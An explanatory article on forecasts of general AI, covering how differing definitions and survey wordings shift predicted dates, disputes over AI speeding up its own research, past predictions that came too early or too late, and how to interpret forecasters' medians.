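An automated coder could be a long way short of general AI. The AI Futures Project defines it as AI that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using to write software. The group defines a superhuman AI researcher in the same way, but for research staff. Its closest match to general AI is a system that could automate all white-collar work, and its members put the chance of such a system before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

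Under the Forecasting Research Institute's demanding standard, AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists estimate when most of the panel will agree that this has happened, so their answers combine a forecast about AI with one about other people's opinions. This can easily cause confusion. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it had to revise its first report on the panel after an error involving a question of this type.

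Metaculus's general AI question requires less expertise but adds a physical task. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, the system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it as a machine. It must also be able to assemble a model car when connected to suitable robot hardware.

A lower standard for general AI can bring the forecast date forward to the present. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. The survey defined general AI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said it already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. The definition may not explain all of the difference from 2050,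 because this was a small online survey with different respondents.

### Every task or every occupation?

AI Impacts' surveys better test how much the wording matters, because they give researchers from the same population one of two versions of nearly the same question. Some researchers estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimate when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) instructs researchers who get the first version to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

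| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may partly explain it. Perhaps people who think about whole occupations picture obstacles that they overlook when they think about tasks in the abstract.

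Changing the question shifts the answer far more than eight years of progress in AI did. The median forecast for "every task" moved 19 years, from 2061 in 2016 to 2042 in 2024. Most of these researchers probably don't have a settled date in mind.

### Disagreements about progress

Forecasters who agree on which event to predict can still disagree about whether AI will speed up its own development. In autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

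They then extrapolated in several ways, which put the superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes Eli Lifland as saying that his own median had moved from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz thinks the chance in 2027 is a little under 50% and that some people are overreacting.

METR's estimate is for one company, and METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, AI's share of the acceleration would be only about 1.2. The AI Futures Project has also revised its forecast in the other direction. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, partly because the group expected AI to speed up research less before then. Since the forecast moved by years in both directions within twelve months, it shouldn't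 inspire much confidence in any particular year.

Reliability is another source of disagreement. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that AI is in a sense already clever enough for most office jobs, but falls short because it gets confused, makes things up and doesn't act well by itself. He expects these faults to shrink as time horizons grow, but accepts that they might not, for instance if models still can't keep learning after release. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. If this horizon kept doubling every 4.2 months, it would reach eight hours in about six months, so the experts were in effect predicting a sharp slowdown.

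Alexander also thinks a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 could slow progress more than he expects, if developing better algorithms turns out to require more computing power for testing. About 52% of the Cybernews respondents thought general AI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 19% thought current methods were enough.

### Promises that came too early

Researchers have been predicting human-level AI since the field began. In 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation.

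Some more recent predictions have failed too. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions and marked four as missed. Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code. The one correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad. Five hand-picked predictions are too few to give a meaningful success rate, and some missed by more than others. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code by May 2026, so Amodei was wrong by only months, at least for his own company.

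Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to specify what would fulfil the prediction and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true.

### What people expected of Go

Forecasters often expected computer Go to progress more slowly than it did. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or even longer for a computer to beat humans at Go. In 2014, Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, suggested to *Wired* that it might take ten years, though he said he didn't like making predictions. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later. Yamashita's 2011 extrapolation was an exception, as it was off by only a year.

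AI Impacts' 2016 survey asked about a harder version of the Go challenge: beating the best players after training on only as many games as they have played. The survey gave about 50,000 games as a probable figure for Lee Sedol. The median answer was about 18 years, or roughly 2034. No published program appears to have done it yet. Even KataGo's relatively efficient first run used 84 times as many games as Lee's estimated total. Few developers have much reason to try, because programs can easily generate more practice games, so the lack of success is only weak evidence that the task is difficult.

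### Forecasts that were too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared his own and other people's forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. The table combines some of his examples with others from the Forecasting Research Institute and its panel.

| Milestone | Forecast | What happened |
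|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% (2022) | July 2025 |
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, 2025) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, 2025) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 (panel medians, April–May 2026) | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
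| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were more optimistic than most. A single event with a 2.3% chance could be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation when so many errors are in the same direction. However, the errors aren't independent. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Many other forecasters may have made the same mistake.

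The largest error was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. Claude helped to prove one of those seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Whether this counts again depends on how the event is defined, because a mathematician supplied the starting point. It fits much better with the wording in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), where the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve "or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2040.

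Todd concludes that only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. When they promise something within six months, he suggests allowing six to 18. That rule would have worked for Amodei's forecast about code at Anthropic but not for Hinton's about radiologists.

Most of the forecasts that underestimated AI's progress were about work that a computer can check, where AI has improved fastest. Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. So it would be a mistake to shorten every forecast of general AI in proportion to the error on FrontierMath, which was more than three years for Todd. The record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume AI will soon slow down, but it's weaker evidence about how long AI will take to master the remaining kinds of work.

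### What a median can tell a reader

In the simplest case, a median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Adding a condition changes this. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives an 80% chance of general AI before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about

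0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

To reach 50% overall, the conditional chance has to be 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. This is halfway between the panel's median (50% by 2050) and its upper quartile (75% by 2065), which gives a date of around 2057. The calculation is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people, but it shows that these experts don't think general AI is more likely than not by 2050.

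A forecaster's median can also be later than the year they think most likely, because general AI can't arrive much sooner than next year but could take another century. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the scenario *AI 2027* was set in the year Kokotajlo thought most likely, although his median had already moved to 2028 and other members of the team had later ones. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent later compared the old most likely year with new medians, which exaggerated how much the team had changed their minds.

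A group's median also doesn't show how much its members disagree. If half of a panel expects general AI in 2030 and half in 2070, the median can be 2050, a year that nobody on the panel predicted. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in their experts' forecasts came from disagreement between people, and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. The median also depends on who answers. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in AI Impacts' surveys, because those companies now publish less at the venues it samples from.

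The early part of the spread shows how likely forecasters think it is that general AI will arrive soon. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the 2023 survey with a median of 2047, researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts have a lower quartile of 2039, which is a 20% chance by then after allowing for the condition. Alexander, who defines general AI as a system that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.
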